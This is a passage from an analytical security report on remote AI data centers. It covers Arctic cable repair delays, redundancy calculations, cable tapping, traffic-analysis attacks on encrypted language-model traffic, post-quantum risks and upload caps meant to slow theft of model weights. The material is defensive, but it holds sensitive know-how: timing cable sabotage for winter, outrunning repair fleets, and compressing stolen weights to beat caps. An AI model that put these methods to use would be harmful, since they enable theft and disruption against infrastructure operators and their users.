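The second wait was much longer because the ice cut the cable in midwinter, on January 18, 2025. The break limited internet service for about 20,000 people (Anchorage Daily News, *Beaufort Sea ice cuts fiber-optic cable*, 2025). Quintillion sent ships in July, but they had to wait for the ice to open before rounding Point Barrow. In October the company announced that it had repaired and buried the cable, ending a disruption of nearly nine months (Broadband Breakfast, *Quintillion Completes Arctic Cable Burial,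 Restores Connectivity After 9 Months*, 2025).

The break was close to shore and at a modest depth, so the repair would have been fairly simple in warmer water. The season determined how long the outage lasted. A saboteur could choose the season, and a cut in January would do far more harm than the same cut in August.

The Norwegian coast near Narvik stays free of ice. Off western Greenland, the sea around Nuuk and Sisimiut is also usually open in winter, but the long fjord to Kangerlussuaq freezes. Ice could keep repair ships from reaching a cable in that fjord for months, so an overland cable to the coast would be better for the proposed campus, even though it would be harder to build.

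### Repair as a queue

Cable owners share a small fleet of repair ships. Nikolich and Gallo estimate that there are 150 to 200 faults a year and about 22 ships equipped to repair them. ICPC counted over 170 repairs in 2025, according to ITU's *Submarine cable resilience*. ITU finds 20 to 25 ships dedicated to repairs. Some sources count about 70, but most of those are laying new cable or no longer in active service.

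Cable repairs averaged 199 a year from 2013 to 2024, which would be about nine a year for each of 22 ships. If each job took two weeks, the ships would be busy about a third of the time. But most ships serve one region under contract, so they are not interchangeable worldwide. ITU counts just one for the maintenance zone that covers North America's Pacific side and one for the seas around southern Africa. A few cables in high-risk areas also take up half of the world's repair capacity every year, according to an ICPC expert quoted in Digital Watch's *Anticipating and Mitigating Risks Along the Global Subsea Network*.

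When several cables in one region fail together, they have to wait their turn for a repair ship. Suppose a region has two ships and each repair takes 15 days. If five cables break on the same day, the ships finish two by day 15, two more by day 30 and the last by day 45, so the last cable is out three times as long as the first. The two ships can repair one cable every seven and a half days on average, so an attacker who cut one a week would make the backlog grow for as long as the attacks continued. Nikolich and Gallo warn about this danger.

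Accidents have already produced such lines. In February 2023, five of Vietnam's international undersea cables were damaged within a short time, and full restoration took nine months. Vietnam's internet slowed but kept working because the country also has land links through its neighbors. In March 2024, an underwater landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables and affected 13 countries. The first repair ship arrived weeks later, according to Munga's *The UN's AI Agenda Must Prioritize Undersea Cables* (2026).

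Even when only one cable breaks, most of the outage can be spent waiting for a repair ship and a permit. The Indigo-West cable between Perth and Singapore failed on December 3, 2025. The network provider, GSL, reported in *Indigo-West Submarine Cable System Fault (Perth to Singapore)* (2025) that a ship would be free in mid-January and that the Indonesian permit would take about 45 days. GSL expected the repair to end on January 30, 58 days after the failure, with the ship at the site for about a week.

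Several cables cut at once can sometimes be repaired quickly. A container ship dragging its anchor severed four cables near Shantou, China, on February 21, 2023, in water too shallow for ordinary cable ships. The repair company already had a list of local barges it could hire. One arrived a week later, and all four cables were working again within three weeks. The breaks were close together, near the shore and in one country's waters, which helped.

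Neighboring repair regions can also lend each other ships when they have one to spare. In 2013 all the ships serving Southeast Asia were busy, so an owner there borrowed one from the Yokohama Zone, the shared maintenance region for East Asia. ITU estimates that this kind of help saves 10 to 14 days.

The Yokohama Zone also has a political weakness. One of its three operators, S.B. Submarine Systems of Shanghai, is majority-owned by a company that state-owned China Telecom controls. S.B. Submarine Systems has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta. Nikolich and Gallo point out that in a war over Taiwan, Beijing "could simply decline to sail and repair" and would not have to sabotage anything.

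Three ships serve the zone under contracts that total two ships' time over the year, so losing one operator would hurt repairs. The Japanese and South Korean operators would remain, if they could get insurance for a war zone. A cable between Greenland and Iceland would not be directly affected, since other companies' ships maintain it. The indirect effect could still be serious, because the owners of Pacific cables would then be competing for ships everywhere else.

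ITU also notes that when demand is high, the available repair ships often go first to the busiest or most commercially important routes. A remote data center's cable might have to wait behind one serving a whole country. The data center's owner could pay for a private maintenance agreement, which gives more control over priority but less backup if the contracted ship is unavailable.

### Working out the downtime of one cable and of two

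The average effect of breaks and repairs is easy to calculate. If F is the average time a cable works between failures and R is the average repair time, the share of time it is unavailable is

u = R / (F + R)

For example, if a cable works for 1,460 days (four years) between failures and takes 40 days to repair, then u = 40 / 1,500, or 2.7 percent, which is about 9.7 days of outage a year.

With two independent cables, the site is offline only when both are down. The chance of that is u × u, or about 0.07 percent, which is roughly 6 hours a year. In theory, the second cable cuts downtime by more than 97 percent.

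That result depends on the word "independent". Suppose one failure in ten hits both cables, for example because they share a landing station. The shared failures contribute 0.1u. The other nine tenths are still independent, so they contribute (0.9u)². The total is

0.1u + (0.9u)² = 0.32 percent

or about 1.2 days a year. That is almost five times the downtime of two truly independent cables, and more than four fifths of it comes from the shared failures. A third cable through the same station would barely help. It would nearly eliminate the independent part, but the shared failures would still cost the site about a day a year. The next dollar would be better spent on a second landing station.

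Repair time matters as much as the number of cables. If each repair took 272 days, roughly as long as the Alaskan disruption of 2025, a single cable would be down 57 days a year on average. Two independent cables would be down at the same time for 9 days a year, only slightly better than one cable with 40-day repairs. Two cables in icy water are not independent, because the same winter can damage one and keep repair ships from reaching the other.

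The illustrative failure rate may also be too low for the Arctic. Quintillion's cable broke three times between June 2023 and January 2025. It was out of service for more than a third of the 28 months from the first break to the October 2025 announcement, even without counting the April 2024 break. Measuring from a break to a repair overstates the long-run average downtime, but more than a third is far above 2.7 percent.

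The average of 6 hours a year with both cables down does not apply to sabotage, because the formula treats failures as chance events. An attacker will cut both cables on the same night, and may wait for winter to do it. According to Nikolich and Gallo, Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted a covert Russian exercise off Norway in spring 2026, in which deep-sea submersibles were rehearsing the use of a weapon against both of Svalbard's cables. To prepare for such an attack, the owner needs to know how long the site can manage without either cable, and whether that is longer than the slowest plausible repair.

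### Satellites as a backup

Satellites could not take over the traffic of the world's undersea cables, as network researcher Geoff Huston argues in CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*. A single data center needs far less capacity, and whether satellites could carry its traffic depends on what the data center does.

The text service described earlier needs about 320 megabits per second. Eight ordinary low-orbit satellite terminals, each sending 40 megabits per second, could in principle carry that, but terminals at one site share the capacity of the satellites overhead, and a real system would need spare capacity. SpaceX has advertised larger Starlink ground stations with up to 10 gigabits per second in each direction. A text service could therefore keep running over satellite links if its owner had installed and tested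 the equipment beforehand. A site that produces video, or trains a model jointly with another campus, could easily need more bandwidth than those links provide.

Satellite coverage is a further problem in the far north. At the latitude of Narvik or Kangerlussuaq, a geostationary satellite, which orbits high above the equator, can be 13 to 15 degrees above the horizon, high enough for a dish to reach it if no mountain is in the way. On Svalbard it is at about 3 degrees, and farther north it drops below the horizon. Mikelsaar's claim that geostationary satellites do not cover the Arctic is therefore too strong for the sites in question, and she herself mentions towns in eastern Greenland that get their internet from them. Low satellites on polar orbits pass over the whole region, and Norway has put broadband equipment on two satellites whose elongated orbits keep them above the Arctic for long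 periods.

A satellite backup can also fail at its far end, because the ground station that receives the traffic needs fiber to send it on. On Svalbard, the antennas of the satellite company OneWeb are near the landing place of the same two cables that the backup would replace. If both cables broke, traffic that came down at that station would go no farther. The owner of a data center should therefore ask where the backup link reaches the ground and which cables it uses after that.

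In Alaska in 2025, Quintillion responded to a break in its undersea cable by leasing satellite capacity through a ground station in Nome and distributing it to other towns over the part of the cable that still worked. The towns regained service in stages from late February to mid-March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At Last, Quintillion Completes Arctic Cable Repair*, so even the first waited more than a month after the break. If the cable had broken in two places, this arrangement might not have worked.

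A faster backup link would also help a thief. At 10 gigabits per second, copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take 27 minutes instead of four and a half days.

### New routes and reserved ships

The surest remedy is a second route that shares nothing with the first. According to the ITU, a cable across an ocean takes up to about 30 months to plan and install, and one from an archipelago to the mainland 16 to 24 months. Permits alone take 6 to 12 months.

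An AI company could often afford a second cable. If a site as expensive as Narvik, at $3.5 billion, depended on a single undersea cable and its owner wrote off the site's cost over five years, each idle day would waste about $1.9 million. In the example above, a second cable prevents 8.5 to 9.5 days of outage a year, worth $16 million to $18 million. Undersea cable costs very roughly $40,000 per kilometer, more in ice, so 2,500 kilometers would cost about $100 million and pay for itself in around six years. The case for a second cable is much weaker at a site that only trains models, since training can continue through an outage.

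Public money is also going into new routes. The EU has committed over €600 million to network backbones, mostly undersea cables, and plans another €347 million for 2026 and 2027. Several Arctic cables are planned, including the EU's proposed Greenland cable and Polar Connect, a 10,000-kilometer line that Nordic research networks want to run from Sweden across the Arctic Ocean to Japan and North America by around 2030. Polar Connect would pass close to Svalbard, in the waters where the Russian submersibles were practicing.

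The board of an Alaska state development agency approved a $75 million company in October 2026 to invest in undersea and land fiber, hoping to keep the state from being a "data cul-de-sac" (Alaska News' *AIDEA board approves $75 million fiber company, bars partners on restricted lists* (2026)). Quintillion has planned an overland backup to Utqiagvik, which would not depend on the ice, and has surveyed an undersea route from Nome to Homer in the south. GCI has since bought Quintillion's network, for $310 million according to Fazal (2026), in *Telecom news*. GCI says the deal will make service more reliable and repairs quicker (Krishnan (2026), in *GCI Completes Acquisition of Quintillion*). Common ownership may make it easier to reroute traffic, but it does not by itself add a cable.

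Reserving a ship would shorten the wait for repairs. A new ship costs $100 million to $150 million and takes at least three years to build. About two thirds of the maintenance fleet will reach the end of its working life by 2040, and TeleGeography, a research firm, estimates that the industry needs $3 billion for 15 replacements and five additional ships just to maintain the current level of service.

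Shipowners find it hard to raise money for new ships because their contracts are short. The Yokohama Zone gave its operators 15-year contracts in 1997, which banks accepted as security for new ships. It later shortened them to five years, and the banks became reluctant to lend. Governments may fill part of the gap, and the EU, India and Japan have plans for reserved repair ships. The United States has had no government-operated repair ship since the Navy retired the *Zeus* in 2025, and instead pays private owners to keep ships available.

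Faster permits would cost much less than new ships. Panayamadam estimates that advance agreements with a 72-hour emergency procedure could cut repair times in the Asia-Pacific from 30 days to under 10 with the existing fleet.

Permits and an ordinary cable ship would not help much while the sea is frozen. After the 2025 break, Quintillion therefore had its crews bury the repaired section deeper in the seabed, where the ice will not reach it if the new depth is enough.

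## Tapping a remote link

A tap copies the traffic passing through a cable, so a thief who uses one gets the weights only if the owner sends them down that cable while the tap is in place, and only if the thief can read them. A thief who breaks into a server that holds the weights can take them at any time. A tap may also lead to a break-in if it picks up an engineer's password.

Intelligence agencies have tapped cables at sea, at landing stations and through the telecom companies that run the equipment. Judging by what has become public, they have collected far more on shore than at sea.

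### From the Sea of Okhotsk to Google's private lines

The best-documented tap at sea is Operation Ivy Bells. In the early 1970s the US government learned of a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk that joined a major Soviet naval base on the Kamchatka Peninsula to fleet headquarters in Vladivostok. Navy divers placed a recorder beside it. Hackaday's *Spytech the underwater wire tap* (2026) reports that the Navy delivered tapes of the traffic to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, for about a decade from 1972.

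The Soviet navy trusted the line so much that it left some of the traffic unencrypted, and it never found the tap on its own. The National Interest's *Intelligence Coup* describes how a former NSA analyst with debts revealed the tap at the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980. A press clipping in the CIA reading room recalls that a 1975 article had already discussed American taps on undersea cables along the Soviet coast, yet the Okhotsk tap ran for about five years after that article.

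A modern fiber cable would be harder to tap than the copper Okhotsk cable was in Ivy Bells. A device lying next to a copper cable can pick up its electric signal. In a fiber cable the light stays inside the glass, so a tap has to reach the fiber itself, in a cable that also carries thousands of volts. A fiber pair carrying 10 trillion bits per second also moves about 108 petabytes a day, far too much for a submarine to collect on tapes.

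Public evidence of seabed taps on fiber is thin. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2001, citing former intelligence officials, that the NSA had tapped an undersea fiber cable in the 1990s and struggled to handle the volume of data. The US Navy's submarine *Jimmy Carter* has an extra 30-meter hull section that many analysts believe it uses to tap cables. No cable owner is publicly known to have found a seabed tap on its fiber.

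The evidence of tapping on shore is much stronger. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents showing that the British agency GCHQ had put probes on more than 200 fiber links by 2011, including transatlantic cables where they come ashore in Britain. Telecom companies gave the agency access under secret agreements. The NSA collected traffic from cables in the United States in a similar way, with help from telecom companies that surveillance law required to cooperate.

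One of these disclosures involved links much like those to a remote AI site. The NSA and GCHQ had been copying traffic from the private lines that joined Google's and Yahoo's data centers outside the United States. Like the Soviet navy, the companies had left their traffic unencrypted because no outsider was supposed to have access to the lines. According to one document, the NSA collected more than 181 million records this way in 30 days. The agencies did not need to break into either company's servers. Both companies then encrypted the links.

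A state can tap a cable that crosses its own territory without using a submarine. Since 2009, Swedish law has let the country's signals intelligence agency collect traffic from cables that cross the border, and Norway passed a similar law in 2020. The Danish broadcaster DR reported in 2021 that Danish military intelligence had helped the NSA use cables in Denmark to spy on politicians in neighboring countries. Narvik's land routes to the continent run through these countries, and Greenland's eastern route ends in Denmark.

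These intelligence services are friendly to an American AI company, but a hostile service can take over their taps. In 2024 US officials found that Chinese hackers had got into the systems that American telecom companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

### What a tap on an AI site yields

A tap on an unencrypted link captures everything sent over it, including prompts, answers, code, training data and any weights that the developer sends to the site. At 100 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte model crosses the link in 160 seconds, so a thief only has to be listening during that time to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect because a rival can use them to train an imitation.

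Encryption hides the content, but an observer can still see how much data passes and when, and usually the network addresses at both ends. An observer who saw 2 terabytes leave a training site every few hours might guess that these were checkpoints and infer the size of the model. A change in the pattern could reveal that a run had ended.

Traffic to and from users reveals more, because a language model sends its answer in small pieces as it produces them. Encryption barely changes the length of each piece, so an observer can see the pattern of sizes as well as the timing. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested in *Whisper Leak* whether an observer could recognize a conversation's topic from these patterns alone. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering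 conversations.

For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. In their tests, padding the pieces with random data, sending them in batches and adding decoy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) examined what else encrypted traffic can reveal. From 60,000 exchanges with 10 models, their classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy and the kind of prompt, out of six, with 76.7 percent accuracy. When teams of AI agents worked together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing up to 90.7 percent of the time.

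These figures are probably too high for a tap on a busy cable. Pouryousef and colleagues used small open models and assumed that the observer knew all the possible answers in advance and could tell where each exchange began and ended. A site's main cable may carry thousands of conversations at once.

The owner can make eavesdropping harder still with link encryption. A box at each end of the line encrypts everything as a single stream, including connections that users have already encrypted, so an observer sees one sender and one receiver. If the boxes also fill the gaps with random data, the line carries the same number of bits per second day and night, and the observer learns nothing from the volume or timing of traffic. This padding would be expensive on a shared network, but it costs almost nothing on a 10-gigabit line that the company rents anyway and that carries 320 megabits of text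 per second.

Link encryption stops at the far end of the line, where the traffic branches out to individual users. Beyond that point, an observer can use the techniques in *Whisper Leak* on a remote site's customers as easily as on any other site's.

### Storing traffic now to read it later

An attacker can store encrypted traffic that is unreadable today and may be able to decrypt it later. Encrypted connections usually begin with a key exchange, in which the two ends agree on a secret key over the open line by relying on a mathematical problem that is hard to solve. A cipher such as AES then scrambles the data with that key. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, which key exchange has traditionally relied on, though cryptographers expect AES with long keys to remain secure. An attacker with such a computer and a recording of the whole session,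 including the key exchange, could work out the key and read the data.

Recording the traffic of a remote AI site would be cheap. The text service described earlier sends out 320 megabits per second, or about 1.3 petabytes a year, which fits on about 60 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. An owner has a problem if

x + y > z

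where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years until the link switches to quantum-resistant encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. Suppose z is 8 and y is 2. Weights that lose their value in 3 years are safe, because 3 + 2 is only 5. A user's medical questions, which ought to stay private for 30 years, are not.

Stored traffic therefore mostly threatens the privacy of customers' conversations. Weights go out of date quickly, and their secrecy stops mattering once anyone can download an equally capable model. The exception would be a model with a dangerous skill that no public model had matched by the time somebody decrypted its weights.

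Governments have been pushing the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography for several years. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024 and has now finalized a roadmap with a 2030 deadline, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026). In *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, Ivezic (2026) tracks such dates in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier ones.

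The value of z recently became harder to guess. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged an immediate move to the new encryption, after frontier AI companies privately told the US government about discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency warned adversaries are already collecting data to unlock when AI breakthroughs mature. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch, according to Kovacs (2026), *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

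The companies have not published what they found. The headline of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) goes further than what the NSA said, and Tangermann notes that no company has announced a method that cracks RSA. According to Kanchwala's *AI Fear*, officials see no immediate and widespread threat to existing cryptography. Still, a mathematical discovery can come with much less warning than a quantum computer, which has to be built first.

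A few days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published results on possible limits of the planned quantum-resistant methods, so an owner would be unwise to rely on only one of them.

An AI company that owns both ends of a link can switch much faster than the internet as a whole, because it only has to replace a few boxes. It can also do without a key exchange. A courier could bring the site a memory stick with a new 32-byte key for every minute of the next ten years, about 170 megabytes in all. A thief who stored the traffic would then have no key exchange to break, but the company would have to guard the memory stick.

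### The draft SL5 rules for links between sites

Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network that may join several facilities over long-distance links. They require at least two encryptors from different suppliers, in series, at each such connection. Each encryptor must be validated at Level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Devices at that level must resist physical tampering.

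The second encryptor scrambles what the first has already scrambled, so a thief has to defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues take this from an NSA principle, the Rule of Two. The Swiss company Crypto AG shows the risk of relying on one maker's encryption. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970, and for decades it sold encryption machines with hidden weaknesses to more than a hundred countries. If a customer had encrypted its messages again with another maker's machine, they would have been much harder to read.

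Two suppliers do not guarantee two independent layers, however. Both may buy the same chip or build on the same software library. Both boxes may also use the same kind of key exchange, in which case one mathematical advance would break both layers. Validation does not rule this out, because validated devices may still use elliptic curves. An owner could avoid this shared weakness by giving one box a quantum-resistant key exchange and the other keys delivered by courier.

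The extra devices also reduce uptime. A link needs a matching pair at the far end, which makes four devices in a row. If each is down 0.1 percent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail. A remote site would at least need to keep spares on site.

Thiergart and colleagues set a stricter rule for the Weight Enclave. All enclave traffic that leaves the secured perimeter, even if it is encrypted, must travel in a protected distribution system, a line with hardened conduit and alarms that keep people from reaching the cable. American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence require this only for unencrypted traffic.

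Between two buildings on a campus, this takes a pipe and some sensors, but over 1,000 kilometers it would be a much larger undertaking. The draft calls for guards to respond within five minutes to an alarm in a secured room where protected material lies in the open. If the same limit applied to the cable, guards driving at 60 kilometers per hour could cover 5 kilometers in either direction from each post, so the line would need 100 posts. At sea, guards could not respond at all, and an underwater robot following the cable at 1.5 kilometers per hour would need about four weeks to inspect the same distance once.

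This is probably unintended. The overview recommends protected lines for "nearby connections". The draft allows offices in San Francisco, where engineers would send requests to a model inside an enclave. Read literally, the rule would require the answers to return through hundreds of kilometers of hardened conduit.

A more workable reading is that the answers pass from the enclave into the wider air-gapped network while still inside the secured perimeter. They would then travel to other sites as ordinary network traffic, through the two encryptors. The protected line would matter only where the enclave and the gateway to the wider network are in different buildings. The next version of the draft could clarify this.

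On either reading, the weights stay off the long cable, because Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between enclaves. A tap on a link that followed their rules would pick up encrypted requests, answers and research data, but no complete set of weights.

Still, they are unsure whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance connections against states, even with several validated encryptors in series. They also ask whether FIPS validation is enough or whether a site needs encryptors certified by the NSA, which only the government and its contractors can buy.

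The weak point is more likely to be the equipment than the cipher. A state can bribe a supplier, tamper with a delivery or steal the keys from the staff who handle them. None of these attacks depends on the length of the cable, so a 50-kilometer link under a city is vulnerable to them too.

### Using the fiber as an alarm

The cable can be used to detect somebody approaching it. In distributed acoustic sensing, a device at one end sends light down the fiber and measures the faint reflections from tiny flaws in the glass. Vibrations stretch and squeeze the fiber, which changes the reflections, and the delay before the light returns shows where the vibration is. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) lists road traffic, construction work and leaking pipes among the things the method can detect. *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*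 (2025) used an undersea cable to detect nearby vessels and estimate their distance, with the aim of providing early warning of damage.

*Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks* (Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one acoustic sensing device can monitor tens of kilometers of fiber, sometimes more than 100, at a resolution of about a meter. The device can share a fiber with ordinary data, and a test on an 80-kilometer link found no effect on the traffic. It normally cannot monitor fiber beyond an amplifier, so a 1,000-kilometer land cable would need about a dozen devices, one in each amplifier hut. Some undersea systems are designed to let the echoes that the device measures return through the repeaters.

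Telecom cables also don't pick up vibrations very well, because manufacturers design them to shield the fiber from outside movement. Awwad and colleagues tested a 1,145-meter cable in Lannion, France, and found that the first 60 meters or so, which lay on the surface, picked up vibrations much less consistently than the buried part. A long northern cable passes through soil, rock, ducts and perhaps along power lines, so its owner would have to learn which stretches barely pick up vibrations.

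Acoustic sensing detects people handling a cable, so it will miss a tap installed before the monitoring began. It is also little use against a tap inside a landing station, where staff routinely handle the equipment. In those cases the owner has to look for the small loss of light that the tap causes.

Finding a weak tap takes a lot of measuring. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculated how much for a method that scatters light off sound waves in the glass. If the tap takes a small fraction ρ of the light, the number of probes k that the owner needs grows as

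k ∝ 1 / ρ²

Finding a tap that takes a tenth as much light thus requires 100 times as many probes. If the owner could find a 1 percent tap in one second, finding a 0.01 percent tap would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Two terabytes of weights would pass the tap in the first 160 seconds.

Distance makes this worse, because the fiber also weakens the probe light. The paper's numerical example uses a fiber with 100 segments, each passing 98 percent of the light. That loss alone raises the number of probes about sevenfold, and with 200 segments the increase would be more than fiftyfold.

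These results are theoretical. A thief who diverts less light also gets a noisier copy, and Adhikari and Nötzel assume the worst case when they estimate how much data a thief could take before detection. *Quantum Information-Theoretic Analysis of Optical Fiber Sensing via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering* (2026) cites an experiment that located an eavesdropper with the same technique, but calls reliable detection "a fundamental challenge". An owner who encrypts the link on the assumption that it is tapped doesn't depend on detection.

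### Are remote links easier to tap?

A remote site has fewer cables for an eavesdropper to tap, and if it has only one, a single tap captures all its traffic. A well-connected data center can spread its traffic over many routes, so a tap on one captures only part of it. Much of a remote site's cable also runs through places where nobody would notice a visitor. The person who cut the Evenes cable had time for four attempts, and nobody has identified who or what removed several kilometers of the Norwegian observatory's cable in 2021.

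On the other hand, fewer people have a reason to be near a remote cable. In a big city, dozens of companies share ducts and exchange buildings, and a stranger in a reflective vest attracts no attention. Greenland's international cables belong to one telecom company with a small staff. But a spy would have only that company to infiltrate, and the data center could not switch to another. Monitoring is probably easier where little else happens. Sensors beside a city street pick up excavators every day, while digging next to a trench in Finnmark in January would stand out, although a repair crew might need hours to get there.

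An owner can stop a tap without sending anyone, however, because the encryptors can cut off the traffic within seconds of an alarm. But anyone who shakes the cable could then interrupt the service.

A remote cable mostly adds to the exposure that any data center has. Traffic from Kangerlussuaq to users in Europe would end up in the same exchanges as traffic from Frankfurt, and the 2013 documents show that agencies preferred to collect on shore. An agency that can tap a fiber on the Arctic seabed can probably find an easier way to get the same data. A tap on the long stretch yields very little if the cable carries one padded, doubly encrypted stream, and a remote site is then nearly as secure against tapping as a well-connected one. The remote site is worse off if the encryption is weak or missing.

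The satellite backup is easier to intercept than any cable, because a satellite beam covers a wide area and anyone inside it can receive the signal. In 2025 researchers from two American universities used about $800 of equipment to pick up unencrypted phone calls, text messages and military traffic from geostationary satellites. A remote site that switches to satellite after a cable break needs the same encryptors on that link as on the cable.

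## Isolating the weights by limiting what can leave

Encrypting traffic on the cable does not stop a thief who has broken into a server that holds the weights, because the stolen copy passes out through the encryptors like any other data. To stop that thief, the owner has to limit how much data can leave the site.

Distance doesn't limit how fast the weights can leave. Sending a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit line takes 27 minutes whether the data center is in Greenland or a suburb of Frankfurt. Having only one cable doesn't help either, since a modern fiber pair could move the file in under two seconds.

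### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs to send the weights out follows from a simple rule:

time = size of the weights / (compression factor × outgoing rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The outgoing rate is how fast the thief can send data, which cannot exceed the combined speed of all the lines out of the site. The illustrative figures below assume 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. For a 6-terabyte model, the times would be three times as long.

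To make the theft take a year without compression, the owner has to cap the outgoing rate at about 0.5 megabits per second, one twenty-thousandth of a 10-gigabit line. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model's weights sixteenfold in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If a thief can do the same with these weights, the cap has to fall to about 32 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

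The cap has to apply to every line at once. A remote site that capped its cable at 0.5 megabits per second but kept an ordinary 40-megabit satellite terminal as a backup would leave a thief a path 80 times as fast. The practical solution is to cap all traffic leaving the room that holds the weights. Everything outside that room, including the cable, the satellite dish and the management network, can then be as fast as the owner likes, so isolating the weights does not require a poorly connected site.

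Software cannot enforce the cap, because a thief who controls the server can change its settings. RAND suggests cables that physically cannot carry more than the permitted rate. The cap only needs to cover outgoing data. Code and training data can come in at full speed through a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back.

### What a cap costs a site that answers users

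A site that serves users needs a cap high enough to carry its answers. Suppose it produces one million tokens a second, enough for about 13 million people to read ten pages a day each. At 16 bits per token, roughly what it takes to number the entries in a model's vocabulary, the site must send 16 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy out the 2 terabytes of weights in 11.6 days, or in about 17 hours if they were compressed sixteenfold.

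In practice the thief could not use the whole line without cutting off every customer, which somebody would notice. But a real cap has to leave room for the busiest hour of the day, so it would be higher than the average traffic. Voice and video would require a much higher cap. Thirty minutes of compressed speech takes up about as much space as 2,400 pages of text, and a site that streamed video to its users could hardly have a useful cap at all.

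Whether a cap can work therefore depends mostly on the ratio between what a site must send out and the size of its weights.

### The proposals of 2024

In 2024, RAND suggested that at SL4, the total data sent over network connections in a year should be no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights, but called for more research on the threshold. For 2 terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of 25 kilobits per second. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any route, including disks and paper.

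| RAND's limit | Time to remove 2 TB | Time after sixteenfold compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL4: 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 15 months |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 40 months | 2.5 months |

Oddly, the SL5 allowance is looser than SL4's for any model under 12 terabytes, because it is a fixed amount. But RAND's SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the tighter limit would presumably still apply to the network lines.

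Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed case for upload limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He expected the lifetime output of a company's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and perhaps smaller. If people used a model far more than that, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Also, much of the text a model processes is input, which doesn't have to leave the site.

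To show how far this might go, Greenblatt imagined GPT-6 writing a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If the site could compress its answers to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the 100 terabytes assumed for the weights. Greenblatt estimated a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance that the limits would at least be a useful defense.

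Output has since grown quickly, and frontier models appear to be far smaller than the 100 terabytes in Greenblatt's example, so a cap on outgoing data now delays theft for less time. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte. At those sizes, a cap alone would delay a theft by about one day. A reader who replied to the post put both the weights and the daily text output of a single data center at 1 to 10 terabytes, which implies a similar delay.

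These figures are for popular public services, though. Greenblatt warned that a cap would protect widely used, weaker models less well. If only a company's own researchers use its strongest model, that model may still send out very little data compared with its size.

### Shrinking the weights helps the thief

Companies already compress models so that they run faster. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a thief can compress them much further, because the compressed copy doesn't have to run and the thief can repair it after getting it out.

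The method splits each layer of the model into small groups of weights and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns. It then does the same with the errors that remain, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the full-size model and trains it briefly to repair the damage from compression.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and repair training on one billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data, the model scored only 1.6 percent lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights rather than the repair training. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

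The results for larger models are mixed. Qwen2-7B scored 48.5 percent on MMLU when compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter, compared with 34 percent when compressed with an existing method. The intact model scores around 70 percent in its developer's own tests. Brown and colleagues used only 50 million tokens to repair the compressed model, which may explain the lower score. They also compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be a 160-fold reduction, and found that the rebuilt weights differed little from the originals. They did not test what the rebuilt model could do.

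Nobody has published such a test on a model with a trillion parameters, so sixteenfold is a reasonable planning figure but not an upper limit. The figure is also measured from 16 bits per parameter. If the owner already stores the model at 4 bits, the thief can't compress it as much further.

Compression matters most when the defender has some chance of noticing the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability

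(1 − p)^T

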